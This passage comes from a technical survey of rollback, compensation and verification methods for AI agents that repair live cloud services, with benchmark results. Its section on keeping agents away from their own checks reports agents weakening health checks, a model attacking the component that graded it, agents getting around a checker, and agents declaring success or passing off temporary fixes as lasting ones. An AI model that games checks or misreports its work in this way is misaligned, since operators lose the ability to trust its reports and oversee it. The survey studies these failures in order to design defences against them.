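STRATUS records changes on a stack, a list from which software removes the newest entry first. Suppose an agent makes three changes to the shop's web service:

| Order | Change | Value saved on the stack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower the memory limit from 1 GiB to 512 MiB | 1 GiB |
| 2 | Raise the number of Pods from four to six | 4 |
| 3 | Raise the memory limit from 512 to 768 MiB | 512 MiB |

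The undo agent works from the bottom row up. It sets the limit to 512 MiB, then the number of Pods to four, then the limit to 1 GiB, which returns the shop to its original settings. If it worked from the top down, the shop would end up with a 512 MiB limit and broken exports.

Kubernetes suits this method because the undo agent only has to submit an object's old description, and the controllers then restore the object to match it. The undo agent always goes back to the start of the transaction, without exercising any judgement. Chen and colleagues are exploring a version in which a language model chooses to reverse only some of the changes.

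STRATUS blocks any action that has no corresponding undo before it reaches the cluster. For example, it refuses to delete a namespace, a named group of Kubernetes objects. It turns a file deletion into a move to a backup volume, so the file can be restored. It also blocks commands that combine several shell operations, because nobody could check every possible combination, while a single `kubectl` command is easy to check.

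*POLAR* (2026) criticises this design because the recovery path is just the record of the agent's actions, so a team can audit the rollback only after execution. The criticism is fair for the sequence as a whole, although STRATUS does establish in advance that each action has an undo operation.

Undo stacks also need rules for when they run out of room or a reversing action fails. The framework in *enclawed* (2026) stores a reversing action for each change, by default in up to half of the computer's memory. When it discards an old record to make room, that change becomes permanent. If one reversing action fails, the framework logs the error and continues with the others. This restores as much as possible, but it can leave parts of the system incompatible with each other. If the shop fails to restore its old code but then restores its old database structure, the new code will be running on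 a database it can't use.

### What undo added in the tests

Chen and colleagues measured how much undo helped on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that breaks emulated cloud services and asks an agent to fix them. They used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
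| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Without undo, each new attempt started from the state the last one left, and retrying solved only one more problem than a single attempt. Chen and colleagues conclude that failed repairs make a system harder to fix. The full version, with undo, retried at least once in more than 80% of the problems and at least five times in more than 30%.

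The comparison covers only 13 problems, and other results in the paper make it less impressive. AIOpsLab's own agent, which also has no undo, solved six of the 13 with the same model, so STRATUS without undo is a weak baseline. The 69.2% is also the best of five results on these same problems, each at a different setting of the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. The other four results were between 33% and 56%. On another benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems with or without undo, partly because restarting Pods was enough to clear the alerts in eight of the 18.

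The experiment doesn't test the severity score either. It compares undo with no undo, but it doesn't compare µ with any other rule for deciding when to undo.

### Harm during an attempt

TNR covers only the states between transactions. Chen and colleagues illustrate what can happen inside one with these examples:

| Repair | Severity during the transaction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move programs off a machine | 12, 18, 9 | Kept at 9 |
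| Stop a service, update it, start it again | 15, 22, 11 | Kept at 11 |
| The same, but with a faulty update | 15, 24, 30 | Undone, back to 15 |

In the last row, the severity doubled before STRATUS restored the service. The guarantee held, but customers whose requests failed in the meantime got worse service than if the agent had done nothing.

Retries multiply this harm. STRATUS allows nine retries, so it can make ten attempts. If each attempt took the shop offline for five minutes before being undone, the total would be 50 minutes, more than the monthly error budget of 43.2 minutes. The shop would still satisfy TNR, because the score would return to its starting value after every attempt. The limit of 20 commands doesn't prevent this, since a single command can stop a service and a slow command can run for minutes.

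The shop could measure severity after every command and undo the transaction as soon as the score passed a limit. But a limit of 20 would also cancel the good update in the table, whose score rose to 22 before falling to 11. Any limit from 22 to 29 would let the good update through and stop the faulty one, but nobody would know that range beforehand. It would be easier to limit how much of the error budget an agent may use for one incident. After, say, ten minutes of added downtime, the agent would no longer be allowed to retry.

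### When something else changes the score

The proof assumes that severity changes only when a STRATUS agent changes something. On a live service, severity also changes with traffic, hardware failures and the health of other companies' systems.

Suppose µ is 10 when a transaction begins, and every alert adds 1. The agent's repair clears three alerts, but during the transaction an outside payment provider fails and sets off four new ones. µ is now 11, so STRATUS undoes a good repair. STRATUS can also keep a bad change. If the agent's change causes three alerts while the payment provider recovers and four others clear, µ falls to 9 and the change stays. A canary's control group avoids much of this problem, but a change to the shop's only database has no control group.

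Whether STRATUS undoes a change also depends on when it measures µ. The alert for the shop's broken exports takes almost an hour to fire. If STRATUS measured µ five minutes after lowering the memory limit, the score would be unchanged and STRATUS would keep the lower limit.

Changes made by others can also prevent an exact undo. STRATUS's lock applies to its own agents, so it doesn't stop an engineer who may be working on the same outage. Suppose the agent records a memory limit of 512 MiB at 14:00, the engineer raises it to 2 GiB at 14:05, and the agent's transaction fails at 14:10. Restoring the recorded state would erase the engineer's fix. The undo agent can detect the conflict by checking the version numbers that Kubernetes gives its objects. If it then stops, the engineer's fix would remain, but a person would have to sort out the half-reversed change.

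### A better score with more broken agreements

A single score lets an improvement in one place pay for damage in another. Take weights of 1 for an alert, 3 for a broken agreement and 5 for an unhealthy node, in an invented case:

| | Alerts | Broken agreements | Unhealthy nodes | µ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 + 3 + 5 = 13 |
| After | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 + 9 + 0 = 10 |

The score falls from 13 to 10, so STRATUS would keep the change even though two more agreements are broken. The company would have a healthy machine and fewer alerts, but it might owe refunds to two more groups of customers.

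Giving agreements a higher weight fixes this case but not others. With a weight of 5, the score would rise from 15 to 16, and STRATUS would undo the change. But a change that broke two agreements and cleared ten alerts would leave the score the same, so STRATUS would keep it. A large system can have hundreds of alerts, so whatever the weight, clearing enough of them can outweigh a broken agreement. Counting violations also hides differences between them. The count stays the same if a change repairs one customer's service and breaks another's, or if a service that was failing 1% of requests starts failing all of them.

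A separate hard limit for each agreement would prevent these trades. The system would keep a change only if

µ(after) ≤ µ(before), and
shortfall(after) ≤ shortfall(before) for every agreement

where the shortfall is how far a service is below its promised level, or zero if it meets the promise. In the example, two agreements go from zero to a positive shortfall, so the undo agent would reverse the change whatever the weights. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a more general rule of this kind. An agent's work takes effect only if it meets the conditions of the task and preserves every stated invariant, meaning a property that must always hold. Otherwise the system rolls the work back or compensates for it.

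The shop would have to measure the shortfall over minutes. Its agreement with business customers allows 216 minutes of downtime in 30 days, so if none of that had been used, a ten-minute transaction could take the whole service down without breaking the agreement. But measurements over minutes are noisier. If the shop had twenty agreements, one could easily look worse by chance, as one of twenty canary metrics can, and the shop would then undo a good repair.

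A more serious drawback is that some good repairs break an agreement. If the database can handle only 60% of its normal load, switching off sales reports may keep the checkout working. A hard limit on the reporting agreement would block that repair and prolong the larger failure. It therefore makes sense to set hard limits only for agreements that nothing could justify breaking, such as those on payments and data protection, and to weigh the rest in the score. Managers would have to sort the agreements into these two groups before an outage, while there is still time to debate them.

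### What no rollback can restore

It is reasonable to assume that a change to a number in a configuration file can be undone exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo is hard to achieve for an application's internal state and for its interactions with outside systems.

The saved description of a storage volume includes its size and type but not its contents. If an agent deletes the volume and the undo agent submits the old description, Kubernetes will typically create an empty volume of the right size. Recovering the deleted data requires a separate copy.

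A company cannot recall an email from a customer's inbox, though it can send a correction. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *GOEX*, an early design for running agents' actions safely, that email services let a sender take back a message only for a short time, if at all.

A refund returns the money in a second payment, but it doesn't undo the effects of the first. The customer may have been short of money for three days, and the shop may have paid a fee on both payments.

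Undoing a database change can lose or hide data if new code has already used it. Suppose an agent deploys a version of a shop that saves delivery addresses in a new database column and stops filling the old one. The shop takes one order a second. Twenty minutes later, the error rate rises and the undo begins, but 1,200 orders now have an address only in the new column. If the undo removes that column, it destroys those addresses. If it restores the old code and leaves the column, the old code reads the old column, which is empty for those orders. If it restores a copy of the database from before the change, the orders disappear, even though the customers have paid.

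Engineers avoid the last problem by splitting the change into steps. They add the new column first, have the new code fill both columns, and remove the old one only when they're sure they won't need to go back. Until then, the old version can take over at any time. An agent can follow the same procedure, but a gate would have to enforce it, because skipping steps works equally well until someone needs to undo the change.

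### Compensation

When a system can't undo an action directly, it can sometimes take another that offsets it. In 1987, database researchers described this method as a "saga", which divides a long job into steps, each with its own compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to groups of agents. In its travel example, the compensation for booking a flight is to cancel it "with applicable fees", which leaves the traveller without a flight, as before, but with less money. Compensation is meant to restore an acceptable state rather than an identical one, so TNR's proof doesn't apply to it. Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems, including the timing of a Thanksgiving dinner, but not on live services.

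GOEX combines undo with limits on permissions. A person checks the result after the agent has acted, on the theory that judging an outcome is easier than reading the code that will produce it. If the result is wrong, the system reverses it. How much it can reverse depends on its access. With full control of a database, it can restore earlier contents, but for an email account it might have to save a copy of each message before deleting it. For actions that can't be undone, the user limits the possible damage in advance, for example by letting the agent read emails but not send them.

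*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves recovery from the language model to ordinary code, which records each tool call. When a call fails, the code retries it if the error looks temporary, and then asks a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, the code uses the record to compensate for the completed steps, starting with those that depend on others, because a later step may already have used data from an earlier one. Developers can name the compensating tool for each action, and a model looks for one if they haven't.

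In the hardest test by Perera and colleagues, an agent had to book three flights, but the third booking was rigged to fail. The agent then had to cancel the first two. Each system tried three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. RAC succeeded twice, SagaLLM once, and an ordinary agent never, even with instructions to recover from failures. With the more capable GPT-5.4, none succeeded in three attempts. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it. But the results suggest that a better model doesn't automatically make recovery reliable.

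Compensation can also run out of control. In a separate test without limits, SagaLLM kept changing its plan and gave up only after about 34,000 unnecessary compensations, each of which would have been another change on a live service.

### Cordon: hold the effects until the end

A system can sometimes avoid having to undo an action by delaying its effects. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent edits a file, Cordon changes a private copy that only the agent sees. When the agent sends a message, Cordon holds it in an outbox. At the end of the task, Cordon checks all the edits and messages together against a set of rules. If they pass, it copies the edits into the real files and sends the messages. If not, it discards them all.

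Checking the whole task can reveal problems that checking each step alone would miss. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and drafts a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is normal, but together they could leak the key. Cordon records that the message came from the log and can hold the message back.

The researchers ran 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action every time. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as output filters and permission prompts, stopped 14 of these actions before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the perfect score is little evidence of how Cordon would handle risks they didn't foresee.

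The rollback results are less open to that objection. In 15 trials of failed tasks, Cordon typically discarded the changes in about 4 milliseconds, and the task could resume every time. A common Git command for restoring files typically left 73 differences behind, and the task could never resume. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials, but failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions, which Git doesn't fully restore.

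One of the risky tasks was a clean-up command that deleted far more files than the rules allowed, much like the script in the stock-options case. Cordon could have discarded such a deletion without losing any files, as long as its private copy included the folders the links pointed to.

The method doesn't suit every production change. A private copy can show what a configuration file will contain, but nobody can tell whether 512 MiB is enough memory until a Pod runs with that limit and serves requests. An outbox fails when the agent needs an answer before it can continue, such as confirmation that a payment went through. Cordon's guarantees cover only actions that pass through it and have effects it can observe. It keeps a record of effects that have already left the system to help people compensate for them.

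### AgentRewind: restore the agent as well

If a rollback restores only the files, the agent still has its old conversation, with all the reasoning that led to the mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores both. It saves the files and the conversation together before each of the agent's decisions. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a short note about what it has learned. The system then restores both from that point and adds the note.

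One test shows why it matters which point an agent returns to. An agent had to repair a software library and leave six deliberately damaged test files untouched. It fixed the library, then ran a tool in the wrong mode, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that carried on from there created new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. Another version started again from the beginning 26 times, losing its good repairs each time, and never finished. AgentRewind returned to just before the wrong command, kept the repairs and completed the task. STRATUS's undo agent, which goes back to the start of a transaction, would have kept the repairs only if the agent had made them in an earlier transaction.

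Zhuang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks that they had assembled:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

This result, obtained with a much newer model, supports the STRATUS experiment's main finding that an agent solves more problems when it can undo its actions. The size of the gain depends on the tasks. Many tasks in the main tests involved operations that their own tools can't reverse, such as dropping a database column, which favours a system with saved copies. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. In the main tests, the agent also received automated feedback after each submission on which requirement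 it had failed, and a live service doesn't provide feedback that reliable.

The third row, the most relevant to production, shows that restoring the conversation but not the files gave a worse result than never rewinding, presumably because the agent had forgotten changes that were still in place. AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's working folder, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reverse network requests or calls to outside services. If an agent changes a live cluster through such a call and then rewinds, the change stays and the note is the agent's only reminder of it.

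Rewinding an agent may cause it to repeat a payment. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers money, returns to a point before the transfer, and then writes the request again. Banks and other services can normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but here the model invents a new number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment. None of the 12 agent frameworks in the paper's survey ensured that a tool call took effect exactly once. The remedy is to have ordinary code assign the number and store it where the rewind doesn't change it.

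Returning to an earlier state also doesn't help if the agent makes the same mistake again. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Anthropic's Claude analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These proportions may be different in operations work, because most of the runs involved research questions rather than repairs to live services, and because a language model made the judgements. AgentRewind's note is one way to stop an agent from repeating a mistake, and the table suggests that it matters a great deal.

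### What to do with an action that has no undo

Automatic recovery is rare in research on agents. Of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 offer any rollback mechanism. Existing recovery systems differ most in how they handle actions with no known way to reverse them.

| System | Treatment of an action with no known undo |
|---|---|
| STRATUS | Refuses it or replaces it with a reversible one |
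| RAC | Runs it, and assumes during recovery that it had no side effects |
| Cordon | Holds an outside effect until the whole task passes its checks; blocks or records actions that it can't observe |
| AgentRewind | Runs it, and leaves any effect outside the working folder in place |
| GOEX | Relies on the permissions that the user granted in advance |

RAC's assumption that an action with no known compensation needs no undoing suits tools that only read data, but it is wrong for production. If nobody had named a compensation for Railway's `volumeDelete` request and the model found none, RAC would run the deletion and later skip it during recovery as if it had been harmless. Perera and colleagues call the assumption a simplification that may need more work.

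Refusing destructive actions, as STRATUS does, is safer, although Chen and colleagues admit that their rules may not catch every one. Refusal also blocks destructive repairs, such as deleting old logs when that is the quickest way to recover a database stopped by a full disk. Moving the logs to a backup volume, if one has room, keeps the repair reversible.

The company that runs the target system can also provide a way to undo the action, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay. This protects every customer, whatever software surrounds the agent.

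## Can a change pass every check and still harm the service?

Gates, canaries and automatic rollbacks all depend on some test of whether the service is healthy. If a harmful change passes that test, the gate opens, the canary widens and the rollback never starts. The online shop could run into this in at least four ways:

- The metric omits something users need. An agent fixes slow product pages by letting the shop reuse stored copies for a day. The pages load quickly and without errors, but they show yesterday's prices.
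- The harm comes after the check. A new version leaks memory and fails three days later.
- The check tests a symptom. A restart clears the alert, but the fault behind it is still there.
- The agent alters what the check measures. It gives a slow health check more time to answer, and the check passes although the program is as slow as before.

Better testing can't remove the problem entirely, as Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper about software that agents write. They describe a requirement gap between what people want and what they have written down, and a model gap between the conditions a test assumes and the real ones. Even a mathematical proof that a program meets its written requirements closes neither gap. They accept that both can close for something as limited as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, but a live service has changing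 users, traffic and suppliers.

### Eight repairs by restart

ITBench, one of the two benchmarks used to evaluate STRATUS, counts a repair problem as solved when its alert clears (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, *Incident-Arena*, 2026). *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent could pass eight of ITBench's 18 repair problems by restarting Pods in a loop, which cleared the alert without fixing the defect.

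Eight of STRATUS's nine successes on ITBench came from restarts. Chen and colleagues explain that the benchmark creates each failure with a program called a fault injector. When STRATUS restarted a failing Pod, the injector no longer recognised it, so the failure stopped. They warn that restarts may not work in reality, especially against lasting faults such as a wrong setting or defective hardware. A real replacement Pod would start from the same template, with the same wrong setting, and fail again.

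Excluding those eight problems, STRATUS solved one of the remaining ten. That figure probably understates its ability, since it might have found proper repairs if the restarts had failed. But its 50% success rate on ITBench is weak evidence that it can repair a lasting fault.

Restarting a service is still a reasonable way to end an outage, and it sometimes fixes the fault too. The danger is treating the incident as resolved afterwards, when the fault may remain. Suppose the shop's web service slowly uses up its database connections and fails every six hours, and an agent takes ten minutes each time to notice and restart it. The agent records four successful repairs a day, but the service is down for 40 minutes a day, which uses up the monthly error budget of 43.2 minutes in just over a day. Counting restarts per service would reveal the pattern, even though every individual check passes.

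A fault can also end on its own just after an agent has done something useless. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that removes most faults after four to twelve minutes. An agent earns credit only if it acts before the scheduled removal and the system recovers and stays healthy. Live systems have no such schedule, so if a traffic peak passes two minutes after an agent restarts a Pod, the restart appears to have fixed the problem.

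### Testing for the fault itself

Clark and colleagues designed SREGym to avoid ITBench's problem. Four of them had also worked on STRATUS, so they were criticising a benchmark on which their own system had done well. They made these changes:

- SREGym creates defects instead of symptoms. A wrong network port, for example, is still wrong after a restart.
- The success check probes the live system and ignores whether the alert has cleared. It measures the share of user requests that succeed, and it also examines the running programs and the cluster.
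- The check tests whether the original fault is gone.
- For failures that tend to return, the check keeps observing the system to distinguish recovery from relapse.

The last item matters most for metastable failures, in which a brief disturbance starts an overload that continues after the disturbance ends. In one SREGym problem, programs wait only 50 milliseconds for an answer and retry up to 30 times. The service handles 3,000 requests a second until a short burst of processor load delays answers past that limit. Every program then retries at once, and the retries keep the service overloaded after the burst ends. A restart clears the pending retries, so all the checks may pass for a while. If nobody corrects the settings, the next burst could start the overload again.

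A company can copy only part of this design. SREGym plants the fault, so its designers know what to look for, whereas during a real outage nobody may know the cause. The shop could get closer by requiring the agent to state a measurable cause before it acts, such as "open database connections rise by 50 an hour". Ordinary software would then measure that number after the repair. If a restart resets the count to zero and the count starts climbing again, the fault is still there.

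It also helps to run the success check before the repair, when it should fail. For every task in their benchmark, Fu and colleagues verify that a known correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails. For the shop's broken exports, a check that loads the status page would pass before and after any repair, so the agent can't use it to tell whether the repair worked.

### Three weak checks

STRATUS stops working on a failure only when three checks pass, rather than relying on the alert alone, because each check gives only a partial picture of the system's health.

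| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The alert has cleared | The reported failure is still happening | A fault that never triggered an alert |
| User requests succeed | Errors that no alert covers | A wrong answer sent with a success code |
| Components are healthy | A crashed Pod whose work the other Pods have taken over | A running program that does the wrong thing |

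The three checks catch more faults together than alone, as long as they miss different ones. If each missed 30% of faults, and the misses were independent, all three together would miss 2.7% (0.3³). Combining them also produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of good repairs, about 14% of good repairs will fail at least one.

But the misses aren't independent, because some faults get past all three checks for the same reason. The clearest example is wrong data served quickly. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the data. The test values were predictable, so the program could recalculate them on request instead. This was a coding task, but the shop's outdated prices are the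 same kind of failure. The slow-page alert clears, every request succeeds and every Pod is healthy.

Missing answers can also look like successful ones. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in the software that runs an AI agent, describes 13 hours in which the system generated a reply to every user message but emptied each one before it reached the user. A metric that counted replies would presumably have looked normal.

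Sometimes a metric improves because users have given up. If two-thirds of the customers who need the shop's broken exports stop trying, the error rate falls from 1.5% to about 0.5% and the urgent alert clears, even though every export still fails.

A check can detect wrong data only if it has the right answer to compare against. Fu and colleagues use probes that write a value and read it back, look for duplicate records, and test whether messages arrive in order. For the shop, a test customer could change the price of a hidden product every few minutes and then load the page. That would expose the day-old copies at once, but only because someone thought to test prices. It wouldn't reveal that the agent had also changed how the shop rounds sales tax.

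Some harm doesn't affect users until much later. The longest silent failure in *When Errors Become Narratives* was a backup that failed for 60 days because of a permission error. An agent could cause the same harm with a plausible repair. Suppose the shop's database is slow every night during the backup, and the agent switches the backup off. Response times improve, errors fall and all three of STRATUS's checks pass. The shop would need a separate rule, for instance that the newest backup it has successfully restored must be less than a week old.

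### When the check comes too soon

A repair may pass a test only because the agent ran the test before the fault returned. Fu and colleagues demonstrated this with a database fault that a hidden process reintroduced about once a second, so no repair could last. In 17 attempts, the agent reported the fault resolved 11 times, each time after a test write that happened to succeed just before the fault returned. When the fault stayed fixed, all 17 reports were correct. One successful write is weak evidence if half of all test writes succeed by luck, but ten writes at random moments would all succeed by luck only about once in a thousand tries.

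The main Incident-Arena benchmark tests for slower problems. Agents have an hour to repair applications on a test cluster while simulated users keep sending requests. The benchmark then stops the agent and measures errors, response times and completed work for three minutes. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to test whether the repair lasts. Ten recent AI models made 3,000 attempts, and about 1,900 failed. In 782 of the failures, the change was in place when the agent declared success but didn't survive the restart or the next trigger. In 756 failures, including some of those 782, the service was still outside its limits when the agent declared success.

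Many of the agents that stopped too soon had found the right repair. In 340 attempts, the agent took every necessary action and broke no safety rule, but the service hadn't recovered. Sometimes a queue of delayed work was still emptying. More often, the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that the agent never cleaned up.

Judging by the results, telling the agent to keep watching is unlikely to solve this. Among attempts that included the full repair, agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time. Those that took ten minutes or more passed 19%. Agents that are struggling probably take longer, which would explain some of the difference. But agents that wait also tend to keep making changes, and some damage their own repairs. In 38 attempts, an agent repaired a limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

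*DevOps-Gym* (2026) gives another reason not to leave monitoring to agents. Agents did very badly on its monitoring tasks, and even some of the best models at the time scored zero. The agents often kept analysing earlier readings and stopped checking the live system. Newer models may do better, but a short script that reads the error rate once a minute doesn't have this problem and costs almost nothing to run.

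Separating the two jobs therefore seems sensible. When the agent declares success, it loses permission to change that service, and ordinary software observes the result and can roll it back. Deciding how long to observe is harder. Three minutes is enough to expose a repair that never worked, but the shop's memory leak takes three days to cause a failure. If agents make 50 changes a day and the shop observes each for three days, it will be watching 150 changes at any time, any of which could be the cause when something fails.

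The shop can shorten the wait by triggering later events early. Incident-Arena's restart does this by immediately clearing any setting that exists only in a program's memory, which would otherwise last until the next maintenance. The shop could also run the nightly jobs early, or send a day's largest exports in ten minutes.

Some harm depends on later events that nobody could trigger early to test a change. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update leaves it too little memory. The original check was correct when it ran. Only permanent monitoring could catch that failure, and by the time it does, the failure may be hard to trace to the earlier change.

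### Five attempts at one gate

Repeated attempts make a gate weaker. If a gate passes a given bad change with probability p, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one pass in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a gate that passes the bad change 20% of the time, five attempts give 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

| Chance of passing on one attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Five attempts | Ten attempts |
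|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |

STRATUS allows up to nine retries, for a total of ten attempts, as in the last column. To keep the total risk at 5% over ten attempts, a gate could pass the bad change only about 0.5% of the time on each attempt.

Retries can also raise the share of accepted changes that are bad. Suppose agents propose 90 good changes and 10 bad ones, and the gate passes good changes 90% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. With one attempt each, 81 good changes and 2 bad ones pass, so about 2.4% of the accepted changes are bad. With up to five attempts each, nearly all 90 good changes and about 6.7 bad ones pass, and the share of bad changes rises to about 7%.

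The formula fits noisy measurements, such as canaries, better than fixed rules. A fixed rule, such as a maximum of five database copies, gives the same answer each time, so resubmitting an identical change achieves nothing. An agent may also revise its change after each rejection, and the revision may correct the fault. But Krentsel and colleagues point out that every failure message and score also reveals what the check rewards, so an agent can end up fitting its change to the check. The chance of a false pass then rises with each attempt, and the table understates the risk.

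There is a little evidence that agents retry more when they have misunderstood the problem. In SREGym's tests without unrelated disturbances, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. However, the difference almost disappeared in tests with disturbances, and it was small with the other model tested.

Limiting the agent to one attempt would be safest, but it would give up the retries that accounted for most of STRATUS's successes on AIOpsLab. Allowing three attempts before calling an engineer is a reasonable compromise, though a gate that wrongly passes a bad change 20% of the time would still have a 49% chance of passing at least one of three bad changes.

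The limit on attempts should apply to the incident and the service, across all the agents involved. If three agents respond to the same alert and each try twice, the gate checks six attempts, and the chance of at least one false pass is 74%. Small variations, such as memory limits of 512, 520 and 530 MiB, should count as attempts at the same change, because treating each as new would restart the count.

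Counting attempts together also lets the gate combine their evidence. Suppose a change fails its canary test once and passes on the second attempt. Most systems would act on the newer result, but the shop could add the two samples together and judge the change on all the requests so far. Repetition would then make a false pass less likely, because a larger sample reveals a real fault more reliably. This works only while the change is essentially the same, so a version with a real correction should start a new sample.

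### Keeping the agent away from its own checks

An agent can weaken a check without intending to deceive. Lengthening a health check's time limit is sometimes the right repair, since a liveness probe that times out too soon can itself cause an outage. But it can also hide the fact that a program has nearly stopped working. An agent that has to clear an alert has a reason to prefer this edit in both cases.

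There is little evidence about how often this happens in operations work. Fu and colleagues had four AI models read the records of their benchmark and flag suspicious behaviour. Among the 2,272 attempts that all four judged, the share flagged ranged from 15% to 68% depending on the judge. Most of the flagged behaviour was minor or had no effect on the result. The share in the most serious category, which includes deliberately passing off a temporary recovery as a lasting repair, ranged from zero to 3.2%. The judges' results differ too much to support a rate. They also exclude attempts that some judges refused to assess, which may include some of the worst.

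An earlier episode is less ambiguous. In a previous version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 attacked the component that graded its work and ran its own code there. Fu and colleagues blame their own design, which had left out part of what the agent needed to submit. The episode shows that a current model can attack its grader during an operations task, at least when the task is badly specified.

More evidence comes from coding tests. Fu and colleagues cite a benchmark of long programming tasks in which agents got around the checker in 10.2% of runs. The rate may be different in operations, because a coding agent often works in the same folder as its tests, while a company can keep its monitoring under accounts that the agent can't use.

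Separating those accounts is the most important defence. In Incident-Arena, the agent can read metrics and logs but can't modify them, and it never sees the final checks. The shop could likewise put its alert rules, thresholds and gate settings under another account. Its probes are harder to protect because they are in the same Deployment as the memory limit, and a Kubernetes role can't protect a single field. An admission rule would have to compare the old and new versions and refuse any edit by the agent's account that changes a probe. If a probe needs changing, the agent could propose that as a separate change, which the shop would judge by other measurements.

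Hiding the checks makes it harder for an agent to correct an honest mistake, because it is told only that it failed. Krentsel and colleagues recommend reserving some of the inputs for the final evaluation. The shop could let the agent use one set of test orders while it works and keep another set for the gate.

Missing data should count as failure, as it does in Incident-Arena. But a fault in the monitoring system would then block every change, including repairs. The shop's list of permitted emergency actions could cover that case too, with an engineer watching the result directly.

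The measurements should also come from outside the system the agent is changing. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a nine-hour outage of a gateway, the component that carried messages to the agent. Three separate alarms failed during the outage. A filter for quiet hours blocked the notifications, including those on the emergency channel. A second monitor wrote a warning to a log but alerted nobody. A restart script reported success without testing whether the gateway worked. The operators then adopted a rule that alerts about the gateway must travel by a route that still works when the gateway is down.

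For the shop, this means running its test customer on another company's network and sending the results to a phone service that doesn't depend on the cluster. The test itself also needs monitoring. In the same study, a watchdog program crashed and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. Its replacement regularly updates a small file, and an independent job raises the alarm if the file goes too long without an update.

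## How reliable are AI agents at operating live systems?

The most useful measurements come from benchmarks that test for the fault itself, because on other benchmarks an agent can score well by restarting Pods without repairing anything. In SREGym's published tests, agents correctly diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of failures and repaired 40.4% to 78.5%. Newer models probably do better, but most of the newer results come from companies that sell the agents. There are no comparable figures for how often agents make a failure worse.

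### How SREGym tests an agent

Clark and colleagues run applications such as a social network and a hotel booking site on a Kubernetes cluster, with simulated users sending requests. They then introduce one of 90 failures. The agent can read metrics, logs and request traces, and it can run `kubectl` commands. It submits a written diagnosis, then tries to repair the system, with a time limit of 30 minutes.

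A separate language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names the component where the fault began. A diagnosis needs at least seven yes answers to pass. This grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. The problem-specific checks described in the previous section grade the repair.

The researchers tested STRATUS with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. They also tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. Each of the four setups attempted every problem three times in a quiet system and three times with noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the failure, such as a Pod that crashes and recovers. The table lists the figure for the quiet system first, then the figure with noise.

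| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |

Each figure is based on 270 runs, so its margin of error is about six percentage points either way, and probably larger because the three runs of each problem tend to have the same outcome. The data therefore don't establish that Claude Code is better than STRATUS in a quiet system when both use the same model.

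Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. It had little effect on repair, except for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, which often ran out of time. According to Clark and colleagues, all the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause, even when it was noise.

### New kinds of failure

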